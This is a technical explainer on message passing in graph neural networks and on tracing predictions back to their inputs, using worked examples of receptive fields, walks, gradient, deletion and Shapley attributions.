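# Message passing in graph neural networks and tracing a prediction back to its inputs

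## What is message passing, and what does it mean to trace a prediction?

A graph is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a vector for each node, using the node's own data and its neighbours'. Almost every GNN does this by message passing. In each layer, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours, combines the messages into one, and uses the result to update its own vector. The GNN then uses the vectors from the last layer to make a prediction. Tracing that prediction means working backwards from the output to find how much each node, edge and feature contributed to it.

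Citation networks are a typical example. Cora, a standard test dataset, has 2,708 scientific papers as its nodes and 5,429 citation links as its edges. Each node's features are 1,433 numbers that record which words occur in the paper, and the task is to sort the papers into seven subject classes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave their model the correct class for only 20 papers per subject. That is very little to learn from using word lists alone, but papers tend to cite others on the same subject, so the links help a good deal. The links carry no data beyond whether they exist.

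In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges, and here the edges carry data. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) uses QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules. The node features include the chemical element, the number of protons and the number of attached hydrogens. The edge features give the type of bond (single, double, triple or aromatic) and, in some models, the distance between the two atoms. The task was to predict 13 properties, such as the energy needed to break the molecule apart. The usual simulation for calculating these properties takes about an hour for one of the larger molecules in the set. For 11 of the 13 properties, the best single model's error was within the limit that chemists accept.

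Message passing was in use before it had that name. Gori and colleagues in 2005 and Scarselli and colleagues in 2009 built networks that repeated one update until the node vectors stopped changing. Bruna and colleagues, drawing on signal processing, defined convolutions on graphs in 2014 through the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the whole graph. This took a lot of computation, and Kipf and Welling reduced it to one fast round of mixing between neighbours per layer. Gilmer and colleagues then showed that at least eight published models were the same algorithm with different functions plugged in, and called the family message passing neural networks. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, surveys twelve fields of application and treats GNNs as the default model for relational data.

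### The equations

Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector that the network holds for node $v$ after layer $t$, also called the node embedding. At the start, $h_v^{(0)}$ is just the node's input features. Write $e_{vw}$ for the features of the edge between $v$ and $w$, and $N(v)$ for the neighbours of $v$. One layer of the scheme that Gilmer and colleagues set out is

$$m_v^{(t+1)} = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M_t\left(h_v^{(t)}, h_w^{(t)}, e_{vw}\right)$$

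$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U_t\left(h_v^{(t)}, m_v^{(t+1)}\right)$$

and after $T$ layers, if the prediction concerns the whole graph,

$$\hat{y} = R\left(\{h_v^{(T)} : v \in G\}\right).$$

The message function $M_t$ computes the message sent along one edge, and it can depend on both endpoints and on the edge itself. The update function $U_t$ combines the sum of the messages arriving at $v$ with $v$'s current embedding. The readout $R$ turns the final embeddings into one prediction for the graph. Training can adjust all three functions. Within a layer, every node uses the same $M_t$ and $U_t$, so a trained network can run on graphs of different sizes. Nodes have no natural order, so neither the sum nor $R$ may depend on the order in which the data list them.

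In Gilmer and colleagues' best molecular model, a small neural network turns the edge features into a matrix, and the message is that matrix times the neighbour's vector. The same carbon atom therefore sends a different message across a double bond than across a single bond.

People often call these steps propagate, aggregate and update. Propagating computes $M_t$ along every edge, aggregating takes the sum, and updating applies $U_t$. Usage varies, though. In software, "propagate" tends to mean the whole layer. In FluxML's *Message passing scheme*, the documentation of a Julia library, the function of that name runs all the steps. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) includes the message in AGGREGATE and calls the update COMBINE. *PyG 2.0* (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used GNN library in which the user can replace the sum with a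 mean, a maximum or something more elaborate.

A tiny example helps. Put four nodes in a line, A – B – C – D, and give each a single number as its feature: 1, 2, 3 and 4. Let the message be the neighbour's current number, and let the update add the incoming sum to the node's own number. Two layers give this:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
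| After layer 2 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 16 |

The final 9 at node A is 3 + 6, A's own number plus B's from the layer before. Going back one more layer, it is 2×1 + 2×2 + 1×3, so A's input counts twice, B's twice and C's once, while D's input of 4 is not included. B's input counts twice because it can cross to A in the first layer and stay there, or stay at B and cross in the second. Unrolling the layers backwards from A gives a tree of all such routes, called the computation tree.

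### GCN, GIN and GAT

Three architectures come up again and again in work on tracing, and each amounts to a choice of message, aggregation and update.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling uses the neighbour's vector as the message, shrunk by a fixed factor that depends on how many edges the two nodes have. Written per node, the layer is

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(t)} \sum_{w \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_w^{(t)}}{\sqrt{d_v d_w}}\right).$$

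Here $W^{(t)}$ is a learned matrix, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$ plus one, because each node also sends a message to itself. With $W$ set to 1, node A in the example gets 1/2 + 2/√6, or about 1.32, after one layer. Descriptions of the GCN differ on the factor that scales each message. Xu and colleagues use a plain average, which would give A 1.5 instead. The factor determines how much each message counts, so tracing a prediction requires knowing which version the code uses.

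Xu and colleagues proposed the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which drops the factor:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\left((1+\epsilon^{(t)})\, h_v^{(t)} + \sum_{w \in N(v)} h_w^{(t)}\right).$$

In a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the message is the neighbour's vector, unchanged. The update multiplies the node's own vector by $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is fixed or learned, adds the sum of the messages, and passes the total through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small neural network. Xu and colleagues chose a sum because it preserves more information than an average or a maximum. For example, if one node has a single neighbour holding a 2 and another has two neighbours holding 2 each, the average and maximum are 2 for both nodes, but the sums are 2 and 4. They proved that a sum over suitably transformed vectors can tell apart any two different collections of neighbours,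 provided the collections' size is bounded and the possible inputs are countable. The four-node example above is a GIN with $\epsilon = 0$ and an MLP that returns its input unchanged.

The graph attention network (GAT) makes the factor depend on the data. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score for each neighbour from the vectors at both ends of the edge, and then turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

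$$s_{vw} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(q^{\top}\,(W h_v \,\Vert\, W h_w)\right), \qquad \alpha_{vw} = \frac{\exp(s_{vw})}{\sum_{u} \exp(s_{vu})}, \qquad h_v' = \sigma\left(\sum_{w} \alpha_{vw} W h_w\right).$$

The sums run over $v$ and its neighbours, $q$ is a learned vector, and the double bar joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers without zeroing them, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If A's weight on B were 0.75 and its weight on itself were 0.25, then with $W$ set to 1 and $\sigma$ left out, A's value after one layer would be 1.75.

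GAT needs a small adjustment to fit the general scheme. The weight on each message depends on every neighbour's score, because the weights share a denominator, but $M_t$ is computed from one edge at a time. To get around this, each message can carry both $\exp(s_{vw})$ and $\exp(s_{vw})\,W h_w$. The aggregation step sums each separately, and the update divides the second sum by the first. The shared denominator also means that changing C's features changes the weight on A's message to B, even if A and the edge between A and B stay the same.

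All three layers produce node embeddings, which the model uses differently depending on the task. For a node-level prediction, such as the subject of one paper in Cora, the model computes the answer from that node's final embedding alone. For a graph-level prediction, such as the energy of a molecule, the readout pools the final embeddings of all the nodes. Edge-level predictions score a pair of nodes, for instance to guess a missing link. The level of the prediction affects which inputs contribute to it. In the four-node example, if the model predicts something about A, the output is 9 and D's input has no effect. If it predicts something about the whole graph by summing the final row, the output is 65, and D's input contributes 20 of that.

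### What an attribution can answer

An attribution is a set of scores for how much each edge, node, feature or route through the network contributed to one prediction. Fey and colleagues give the usual formal definition, in which an attribution for a graph with $F$ features per node is a table with one score for every feature of every node and a list with one score for every edge. This definition specifies the format of the scores but not their meaning. People ask at least three different questions about "importance", and much confusion comes from answering one and reporting the result as the answer to another.

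One question is which inputs could have affected the prediction. We can answer this from the network's connections alone, without the weights or the data. In a two-layer network of this kind, nothing at D can affect A, regardless of training. The answer is certain, but only tells us yes or no for each input.

Tracing a prediction can also mean asking how the output would change if an input were different. For small changes, the derivative gives the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. In the example, raising B's input by 0.1 raises A's result by 0.2, so the derivative is 2. Real embeddings are vectors, so there is one derivative for each pair of an output number and an input number, and the table of these derivatives is called the Jacobian. *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds up the absolute values in that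 table to get one number for the influence of one node on another. An edge is either present or absent, so one can't differentiate with respect to it directly. Fey and colleagues instead multiply every message by a weight that starts at 1 and differentiate with respect to that weight. For large changes, one can remove the input and run the network again.

The remaining question is how the output divides among the inputs. Here the scores must add up to the output, a property called conservation, so each score is one input's share of the output. For example, the output of 9 at node A divides into 2 from A, 4 from B and 3 from C.

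*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sorts the methods for explaining single predictions into four families. Most of these methods either examine how the output changes with the input or divide the output among the inputs. Gradient methods examine change using derivatives, and perturbation methods do so by altering the input and rerunning the model. Surrogate methods also belong in this group, and they fit a simple model, such as a decision tree, to the GNN's behaviour on similar inputs. Decomposition methods divide the output score by passing it back through the layers to the inputs.

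The distinction makes no difference in the example so far, because the model only adds. Setting B's input to zero lowers A's result from 9 to 5, a drop of 4, which equals B's share. Suppose instead that the model caps its output at 5, so that the prediction for A is 5. Every derivative is now zero, because a small change to the sum of 9 leaves it well above the cap. Removing any one input also has no effect, since the sum is 7 without A's input, 5 without B's and 6 without C's, and the output is still 5. By these tests no input matters, yet setting all of them to zero would lower the output to 0. Yuan and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the weaknesses of gradient methods. It can arise in much the same way in a classifier, whose probabilities cannot go above 1 and flatten out when the model is very confident.

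The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, is one way to divide the 5 anyway. To compute it, we set every input to zero, restore the inputs one at a time, and record how much each one raises the output. We then average these increases over all possible orders. In the order A, B, C, the inputs add 2, 3 and 0. In the order B, A, C, B adds 4, A adds 1 and C adds nothing. Averaged over every order, A gets 7/6, B gets 13/6, C gets 10/6 and D gets nothing, which adds up to 5. An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of the inputs, and a graph with 30 edges has over a billion subsets of edges, so in practice people estimate the values by sampling. We also have to decide what value represents a removed input. Zero is a natural choice in this example, but in a real dataset zero may be a meaningful value.

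Whichever question a method answers, its answer should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed and doesn't merely look plausible to a person. The two most common checks are Fidelity+ and Fidelity-. Both treat the inputs that the attribution ranks highest as the explanation. Fidelity+ is the drop in the model's predicted probability when you remove the explanation, so higher is better. Fidelity- is the drop when you keep only the explanation, so lower is better. Yuan and colleagues average both over many graphs and also give a coarser version that counts only how often the predicted class changes.

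*A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) treats Fidelity+ as a measure of whether the explanation is necessary and Fidelity- as a measure of whether it is sufficient. An explanation can score badly on one and well on the other, as the capped example shows if we use the output itself in place of a probability. If the explanation is B alone, removing it changes nothing, so Fidelity+ is 0, as one would expect for an irrelevant input. Keeping only B gives an output of 4, so Fidelity- is 1, which is close to perfect. If the explanation is A and B together, Fidelity+ rises to 2 and Fidelity- falls to 0. Adding inputs to an explanation often improves both scores, and *Zorro* (2021) notes that returning the entire input as the explanation already gets the best possible Fidelity+. Comparisons between methods therefore only make sense for explanations of the same size.

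## Which inputs can reach a prediction, and by which routes?

A node's computation tree shows which inputs could have affected its prediction. We draw it by working backwards from the prediction, one layer at a time, to the input features. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (Jegelka, 2022) defines the tree recursively. With no layers, the tree for node $v$ is $v$'s features. With $t$ layers, it has $v$'s features at the root and one branch for each neighbour, which is that neighbour's tree for $t-1$ layers.

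Each node in a GCN sends a message to itself along an edge called a self-loop. With self-loops, every node in the tree has itself as one of its children, as Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) draw it in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*.

This example again has four nodes and is small enough to work through completely. The edges are now A–B, A–C and B–D, and the features are A = 1, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 5. Every node has a self-loop. Each of the two layers adds up the incoming messages, without weights or a nonlinear function. The prediction is A's value after the second layer.

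| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| After layer 2 | 12 | 18 | 4 | 15 |

A's computation tree has A at the root and A, B and C on the next level. Below those are eight leaves: A, B and C under A; A, B and D under B; and A and C under C. A node or an edge can therefore appear many times. The edge from B to A appears twice, once just below the root and once further down, while the edge from D to B appears only once. Shin and colleagues found the same pattern in the tree for a trained two-layer GAT, where an edge next to the target node appeared twice and an edge one hop further out appeared once.

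### The receptive field

The receptive field of an output is the set of nodes whose inputs can affect it. If a network has $T$ layers and messages pass only between neighbours, the receptive field of a node's embedding contains only nodes within $T$ hops of that node. The proof is by induction. Before the first layer, a node's embedding depends only on its own features. Each layer combines a node's embedding with its neighbours', so if every embedding depends only on inputs within $t$ hops before the layer, it depends only on inputs within $t+1$ hops after it.

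Inputs more than $T$ edges away from a node have exactly zero influence on its output, whatever the weights. If the example had only one layer, A's output would be 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, regardless of D's feature. The precise condition, given in *Reachability Is Not Enough* (Bianchi, 2026), is that no path through the computation contains more than $T$ steps that combine information across an edge, and that every other step works on one node at a time. Parallel branches don't extend the reach unless one feeds into another.

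This gives us a quick check on any tracing method. If it assigns a nonzero score to the features of a node outside the receptive field, the method or the code is wrong. We can also discard the features of those nodes before tracing, which saves a lot of computation when the graph is large and the network is shallow.

The guarantee applies only to the embedding of a single node. A readout over the whole graph lets every node's input reach the prediction, even with one layer. Some architectures also enlarge the receptive field by adding longer connections, such as a virtual node linked to every other node or attention between all pairs of nodes.

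The guarantee covers features but doesn't fully cover edges. A GCN scales each message by a factor that depends on how many edges the sender has. In a one-layer GCN on the example graph, with its weight set to 1, the message from B to A has a factor of 1/√(3×3), or about 0.33. Deleting the edge between B and D raises the factor to 1/√(3×2), or about 0.41. A's output then rises from 1 to about 1.15, even though D's features still have no effect on it. When tracing edges in a GCN, we therefore have to look one hop further out than when tracing features.

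The network may not use every input inside the receptive field. Training may have left the weights along a route close to zero, or the contributions of two routes may cancel. Bianchi's experiments include models with similar reach that use distant inputs very differently. We can use the tree to rule out some inputs, but we need the weights and the data to determine whether the network uses the rest.

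### Layer edges and walks

A network uses the same edge in every layer, so *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) calls one edge in one particular layer a layer edge. A network with $T$ layers on a graph with $E$ directed edges has $E \times T$ layer edges. In the example, the three edges count as six, one per direction, and the self-loops bring the total to ten, so two layers have 20 layer edges. Only 11 of these lie on a route to A's final embedding. The edge from B to D in layer 2, for instance, is not on such a route because no later layer can carry its message to A.

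A walk is a sequence of layer edges, one per layer, that leads from an input to the output. Gui and colleagues call it a message flow. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) writes a walk as the list of nodes it passes through, from the first layer to the last. DBA, for example, means that D's input goes to B in layer 1 and on to A in layer 2. Each leaf of the computation tree is the start of exactly one walk, so there are eight walks to A:

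| Walk | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAA | A → A | A → A | 1 |
| BAA | B → A | A → A | 2 |
| CAA | C → A | A → A | 0 |
| ABA | A → B | B → A | 1 |
| BBA | B → B | B → A | 2 |
| DBA | D → B | B → A | 5 |
| ACA | A → C | C → A | 1 |
| CCA | C → C | C → A | 0 |

The values add up to 12, which is A's output. Each value is the input at the start of its walk, because nothing on the walk changes it. If the layers had fixed weights, we would multiply each input by the weights of the layer edges on its walk, and the total would still equal the output. This doesn't work with nonlinear functions, because the effect of one message then depends on what else arrives at the same node.

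Two of the walks have a value of 0 because C's input is 0. C still has two open routes to A, and raising its input to 1 would raise the output to 14.

We can count walks without listing them. Write $\tilde{A}$ for the adjacency matrix with self-loops, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 1 for each node with itself. With the nodes in the order A, B, C, D,

$$\tilde{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0\\ 1&1&0&1\\ 1&0&1&0\\ 0&1&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde{A}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 3&2&2&1\\ 2&3&1&2\\ 2&1&2&0\\ 1&2&0&2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

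The entry of $\tilde{A}^2$ for target $v$ and source $u$ is $\sum_w \tilde{A}_{vw}\tilde{A}_{wu}$. Each term is 1 if there is a step from $u$ to $w$ and another from $w$ to $v$, and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the two-step walks from $u$ to $v$. The first row is 3, 2, 2, 1, which matches the table, where three walks start at A, two at B, two at C and one at D. Multiplying these counts by the features gives 3×1 + 2×2 + 2×0 + 1×5 = 12. A zero in the matrix means that the source is outside the target's receptive field. For example, C and D are three hops apart, so no two-step walk joins them. For $T$ layers, the walk counts are the entries of $\tilde{A}^T$.

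A walk contains more information than the set of edges it uses. With a third layer, both ABAA and AABA would use the edges A → B, B → A and A → A. In ABAA, A's input moves to B in layer 1, while in AABA it stays at A in layer 1 and moves to B in layer 2. The layers of a trained network have different weights, so these walks can contribute very different amounts. *Higher-Order Explanations* points out that a walk always determines its set of edges, but the edges alone don't show how the prediction used the different layers.

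The disadvantage is the number of walks. If every node has $d$ neighbours and a self-loop, $(d+1)^T$ walks end at each node. With four neighbours per node, about the average in Cora, that is 25 walks for two layers and 15,625 for six. A single hub can also add many walks. If a node's only neighbour has 100 neighbours, 103 two-step walks end at the node. Even in the four-node example, the number of walks to A grows from 3 with one layer to 8, 21 and 55 with two, three and four. With ten layers it is 17,711, although the network has only 100 layer edges.

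The number of nodes in the receptive field also grows quickly at first. Shi, Liang and Wang (2023), in *LMC*, describe the resulting "neighbor explosion" as a main obstacle to training GNNs on large graphs. But a receptive field can't contain more nodes than the graph has, whereas the number of walks keeps multiplying with every layer. How soon the receptive field fills the graph depends on where the target is. Xu and colleagues, in their work on jumping knowledge networks, followed random walks through a social network from Google Plus. A walk starting in the dense core could soon reach almost the whole network, while one starting in a sparse, tree-like part could reach only a small fraction until it got to the core after about five steps, when its reach grew quickly.

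### Nodes with the same tree

The network computes a node's embedding entirely from its computation tree, so two nodes with identical trees, with the same features in the same places, get identical embeddings. This is true for any choice of weights, so training can't make the embeddings differ.

The Weisfeiler–Leman test, an older algorithm, sorts nodes in the same way. It first colours each node by its features. In each round, a node's new colour records its old colour and how many of its neighbours have each colour. After $T$ rounds, two nodes have the same colour exactly when their $T$-layer trees are the same. *On Local Limits of Sparse Random Graphs* (2025) defines the colours directly as trees. Eventually, further rounds stop separating nodes that share a colour, and the colours at that point are called the stable colouring.

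A $T$-layer GNN can't separate two nodes that share a colour after $T$ rounds. For any given graph, some $T$-layer GNN separates every pair of nodes whose colours differ. In *Learning Graph Neural Networks using Exact Compression*, Bollen, Steegmans and colleagues (2023) use this to train on a smaller graph, made by merging nodes that share a colour. They prove that every GNN they consider has the same training loss on both graphs.

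The limit applies to whole graphs as well. No message-passing network of this kind can distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if every node has the feature 1. In both graphs every node has two neighbours, which each have two neighbours, and so on, so all the trees are the same. The two-layer adding network from the example gives every node 9, and a sum readout gives 54 for both graphs. Jegelka lists further properties that such networks can't determine, including a graph's diameter and its total number of cycles. These limits matter for molecules, whose properties often depend on rings and other small groups of atoms.

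This limit rarely comes up with large graphs drawn uniformly at random, because the Weisfeiler–Leman test tells two different ones apart with a probability that approaches 1 as they grow. The test can also distinguish any two different trees, but it fails on regular graphs, in which every node has the same number of neighbours, when the features are also the same. According to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026), the limit assumes that all nodes share the same functions and that those functions have no separate access to the adjacency matrix or to statistics of the whole graph. Giving each node a unique identifier gets around the limit.

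### What this does to a trace

Tracing the graph-level prediction doesn't distinguish the ring from the two triangles either. In both graphs, nine walks start at each node, so the output's derivative with respect to each node's input is 9, and each node contributes 9 to the output of 54.

The prediction for a single node is 9 in both the triangle and the ring, but the traces differ. In the triangle, the nine walks that end at a node start from only three nodes, with three walks from each. In the ring, they start from five nodes, with three walks from the target itself, two from each neighbour and one from each node two hops away. The traces can differ even though the predictions match because the tree contains features but doesn't record which leaves are the same node, whereas a trace adds up the leaves that belong to each node.

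Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) use this fact to build a more powerful network in *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives*. Their simplest example has three layers that sum neighbours' messages without self-loops. In this example, the derivative of a node's output with respect to its own input is the number of three-step walks that return to the node. This is 2 for each node in a triangle and 0 for each node in the ring. Summing these derivatives over the graph and dividing by 6 gives the number of triangles, which an ordinary message-passing network can't count. The researchers pass such derivatives to a second GNN as extra inputs.

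Why does the difference disappear with a sum readout? We can prove that it must, for any undirected graph, by going backwards through the layers. Write $g_v^{(t)}$ for the derivative of the graph-level prediction with respect to $h_v^{(t)}$, the embedding of $v$ after layer $t$. The chain rule gives

$$g_v^{(t)} = \sum_{w \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \left(\frac{\partial h_w^{(t+1)}}{\partial h_v^{(t)}}\right)^{\!\top} g_w^{(t+1)}.$$

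The sum runs over the nodes that $v$ sends messages to. In an undirected graph, $v$ also receives messages from these nodes, and Shi and colleagues use this to write the whole backward pass as another round of message passing. The claim is that nodes with the same stable colour have the same derivative at every layer.

This is true after the last layer because the readout adds up the embeddings before doing anything else, so the derivative is the same for every node. Now suppose that the claim holds at layer $t+1$, and take two nodes $v$ and $v'$ with the same stable colour. We can pair each neighbour of $v$ with a neighbour of $v'$ that has the same colour, since otherwise another round would have separated $v$ from $v'$. By assumption, the two nodes in each pair have the same $g^{(t+1)}$. The matrix in front of it depends only on the embeddings of $v$, $w$ and $w$'s neighbours, and these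 also match. Each term in the sum for $v$ therefore equals a term in the sum for $v'$, so the claim holds at layer $t$ too. At layer 0, the two nodes' input features therefore have the same gradient. Their features are also the same, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the same result for both nodes.

The proof requires an undirected graph. In general, gradients travel along the edges in reverse, which *Cached Operator Reordering* (2023) expresses by transposing the adjacency matrix. Suppose two nodes have the same features and receive no messages, but one sends messages to a single node and the other to ten. Their embeddings are the same, but their gradients will usually differ.

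In a network with $T$ layers, two nodes that share a colour after $T$ rounds of colouring have equal embeddings, but they must share one after $2T$ rounds to guarantee equal attributions. A node's input affects embeddings up to $T$ hops away, and the derivatives there depend on nodes up to $T$ hops further out. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, tested three-layer GCNs on MUTAG, a dataset of 188 molecules. They found 325 pairs of atoms that shared a colour after three rounds, although no symmetry of the molecule maps one to the other. All the pairs had matching embeddings, but only 57.9% had matching plain gradient scores. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient as the input goes from a blank baseline to its real value, gave equal scores for 20.0%.

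These methods always give equal scores to nodes that a true symmetry swaps. A symmetry, or automorphism, is a way of swapping nodes that leaves the features and edges unchanged. In MUTAG, the scores were equal, apart from rounding, for all 731 pairs of atoms that a symmetry swaps. Such pairs are common in chemistry. In Mutagenicity, a larger dataset that many papers on GNN explanations use, 93.4% of the 4,337 molecules have at least one symmetry.

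Ties become a problem when a method reports only the highest-scoring edges. In 25 of the MUTAG molecules, a symmetry swaps two nitro groups. Integrated Gradients gave both groups the same total score, but in six of the 25, the top ten edges included one group and left out the other. Which group was included depended on the order of the edges in the computer's memory. When Xu, Tao and Tan replaced the reported edges with their mirror image, the model's output stayed the same. A chemist reading the explanation could easily conclude that one nitro group mattered and the other didn't. Reporting tied edges together removes the problem, and on MUTAG this added an average of only 0.43 edges to each explanation.

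The model may also treat atoms as interchangeable when a chemist wouldn't. A trace can distinguish two such atoms only if the model reads the difference between them and has learned to use it. In the usual drawing of a nitro group, one oxygen has a double bond and the other a single bond. The GCN in these experiments didn't read bond types, so it had to give both oxygens the same embedding and the same score. A version of GIN that reads bond types separated 99.7% of such pairs on MUTAG, but none when the bond types were replaced by a constant. On Mutagenicity, the version that reads bond types separated only 13.9%.

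## Why is it hard to give an edge, a node or a feature one score?

A GNN takes in the node features only in the first layer, but it uses the graph in every layer. As *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* points out, stacking the layers multiplies the edges together. If every edge has a weight, the output of a network that adds up its messages is a polynomial in those weights. An edge can appear in several terms, and more than once in the same term.

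The example from the previous section is small enough to write out. Its edges are A–B, A–C and B–D, its features are A = 1, B = 2, C = 0 and D = 5, and each of its two layers adds up the incoming messages. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the weights of A–B, B–D and A–C. A weight is 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and the self-loops always have weight 1. After layer 1, A holds $1+2a$, B holds $2+a+5b$ and C holds $c$. Layer 2 then gives A

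$$y = (1+2a) + a(2+a+5b) + c \cdot c = 1 + 4a + a^2 + 5ab + c^2.$$

With all three weights at 1, this is 12, as before. The term $a^2$ comes from the walk ABA, which crosses A–B in both layers, and $5ab$ comes from DBA, which crosses B–D and then A–B.

### Three scores for one edge

Deleting A–B sets $a$ to 0 and lowers the output from 12 to 2, a drop of 10. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $4+2a+5b$, so gradient times weight gives 11. The scores differ because of the walk ABA, which contributes $a^2$ to the output. Deleting the edge removes this contribution of 1, but the derivative of $a^2$ at 1 is 2, so the gradient counts the walk twice.

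Adding up the walks that cross A–B gives 2 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 10, the same score as deleting the edge. But DBA also crosses B–D, so giving both edges its full 5 counts that value twice. Each walk's value could instead be split equally among the edges it crosses, which gives a third set of scores.

| Edge | Deletion | Gradient × weight | Equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | 10 | 11 | 7.5 |
| B–D | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
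| A–C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 18 | 11 |

Only the equal shares satisfy conservation. They add up to 11 because A would still output 1, its own feature, if it had no edges. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients match the equal shares in this example, but they would differ on a walk that crosses one edge twice and another once. Integrated Gradients would give two thirds of the walk's value to the first edge, while the Shapley value would give half to each. *GOAt* (2024) also assigns shares to the features, the trained weights and the activation functions. The 5 from DBA is a product of two edges and D's feature, so each of the three would get 5/3.

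Sharing a walk's value among its edges also makes long walks look weak. If a walk crosses four edges, each gets a quarter of the value, even though the walk needs all four. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) notes that Integrated Gradients on edges has this problem and systematically underestimates information that has to travel far.

Deletion and gradients agree if we score each layer edge separately. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) proves this for linear GNNs. A walk uses one layer edge per layer, so no layer edge can appear twice in the same term. In the example, B → A scores 2 in layer 1 and 8 in layer 2, and A → B scores 1 in layer 1, with either method. The scores within each layer add up to the full output of 12, so adding them across both layers gives 24. We therefore can't add up an edge's layer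 scores to get its share of the prediction.

Deletion and the gradient can disagree about a whole edge in a worse way than 10 against 11. Suppose D's feature is −5 instead of 5. With the other edges in place, the output is $2 - a + a^2$, which is 2 with or without A–B, so deletion gives the edge a score of 0. The gradient is 1 at full edge weight and −1 near zero weight, so even its sign depends on where we measure it.

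To check how often this happens, He and Mishne trained GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five layers on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets, then lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Only a small percentage of the gradients changed sign for node classification, but almost all did for graph classification. A gradient at full weight is therefore weak evidence of how deleting an edge would change a prediction for a whole graph.

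### Edges that depend on each other

Deleting B–D lowers the output by 5 and deleting A–B lowers it by 10, but deleting both lowers it by 10, not 15. D's 5 reaches A only by crossing both edges, so deleting either one removes it from the output.

We can also start with both edges removed, which gives an output of 2, and put them back. Adding B–D alone changes nothing, adding A–B alone adds 5, and adding both adds 10, so an extra 5 arises only when both edges are present. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, 2025) call such an extra amount an interaction. A positive interaction means synergy and a negative one means redundancy. The capped example in the first section has redundancy because A's input alone gave 2, B's alone gave 4, and both together gave 5, an interaction of −1.

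Five common methods, including deletion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, give each input a single score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that these scores correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. They fail for other models because one number per input can't record the combined effects of several inputs.

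Different methods capture different parts of the effect. Ancona and colleagues ranked the pixels in an image of a handwritten digit in two ways, by the effect of deleting each pixel alone and by Integrated Gradients, and then removed pixels starting with the highest-scoring ones. At first, the output changed faster with the single-deletion ranking, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Single deletions were better at finding a few pixels that mattered individually, while Integrated Gradients was better at finding pixels that mattered as a group.

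Reporting interactions as well as single scores solves the problem in principle, but like computing an exact Shapley value, it requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. For a molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues reduced the number of model runs from about a billion to 7,693. They used the fact that a node's embedding depends only on its receptive field. If the readout combines the final embeddings linearly, a group of atoms has no joint effect unless some receptive field contains them all.

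Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, propose scoring groups of edges instead. In their example, a nitro group contributes more as a whole than the sum of its bonds' contributions. They call this synergy, but they measure contributions by deletion, which reverses the pattern. The edges A–B and B–D have synergy in Muschalik and colleagues' sense, yet deleting both has a smaller effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. The joint effect is larger than the sum when inputs can substitute for each other, as in the capped example.

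The method first splits the graph into clusters around nodes with many edges. It then deletes each cluster and keeps those whose deletion has a larger effect than deleting one edge does on average. It chooses the clusters from the graph alone, without using the model. The threshold also favours large clusters, since the combined effect of several ordinary edges can easily exceed the average for one edge without any synergy.

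### Deleting an edge changes the other messages

Deleting an edge stops its message, and in many architectures it also changes how much the remaining messages count, as the previous section showed for a GCN. Averaging can have the same effect. Suppose A averages its own number with those of its neighbours, B and C, in one layer. With A = 1, B = 2 and C = 0, the result is 1. Deleting the edge A–C raises it to 1.5, even though C's message was zero, because A now divides by two instead of three.

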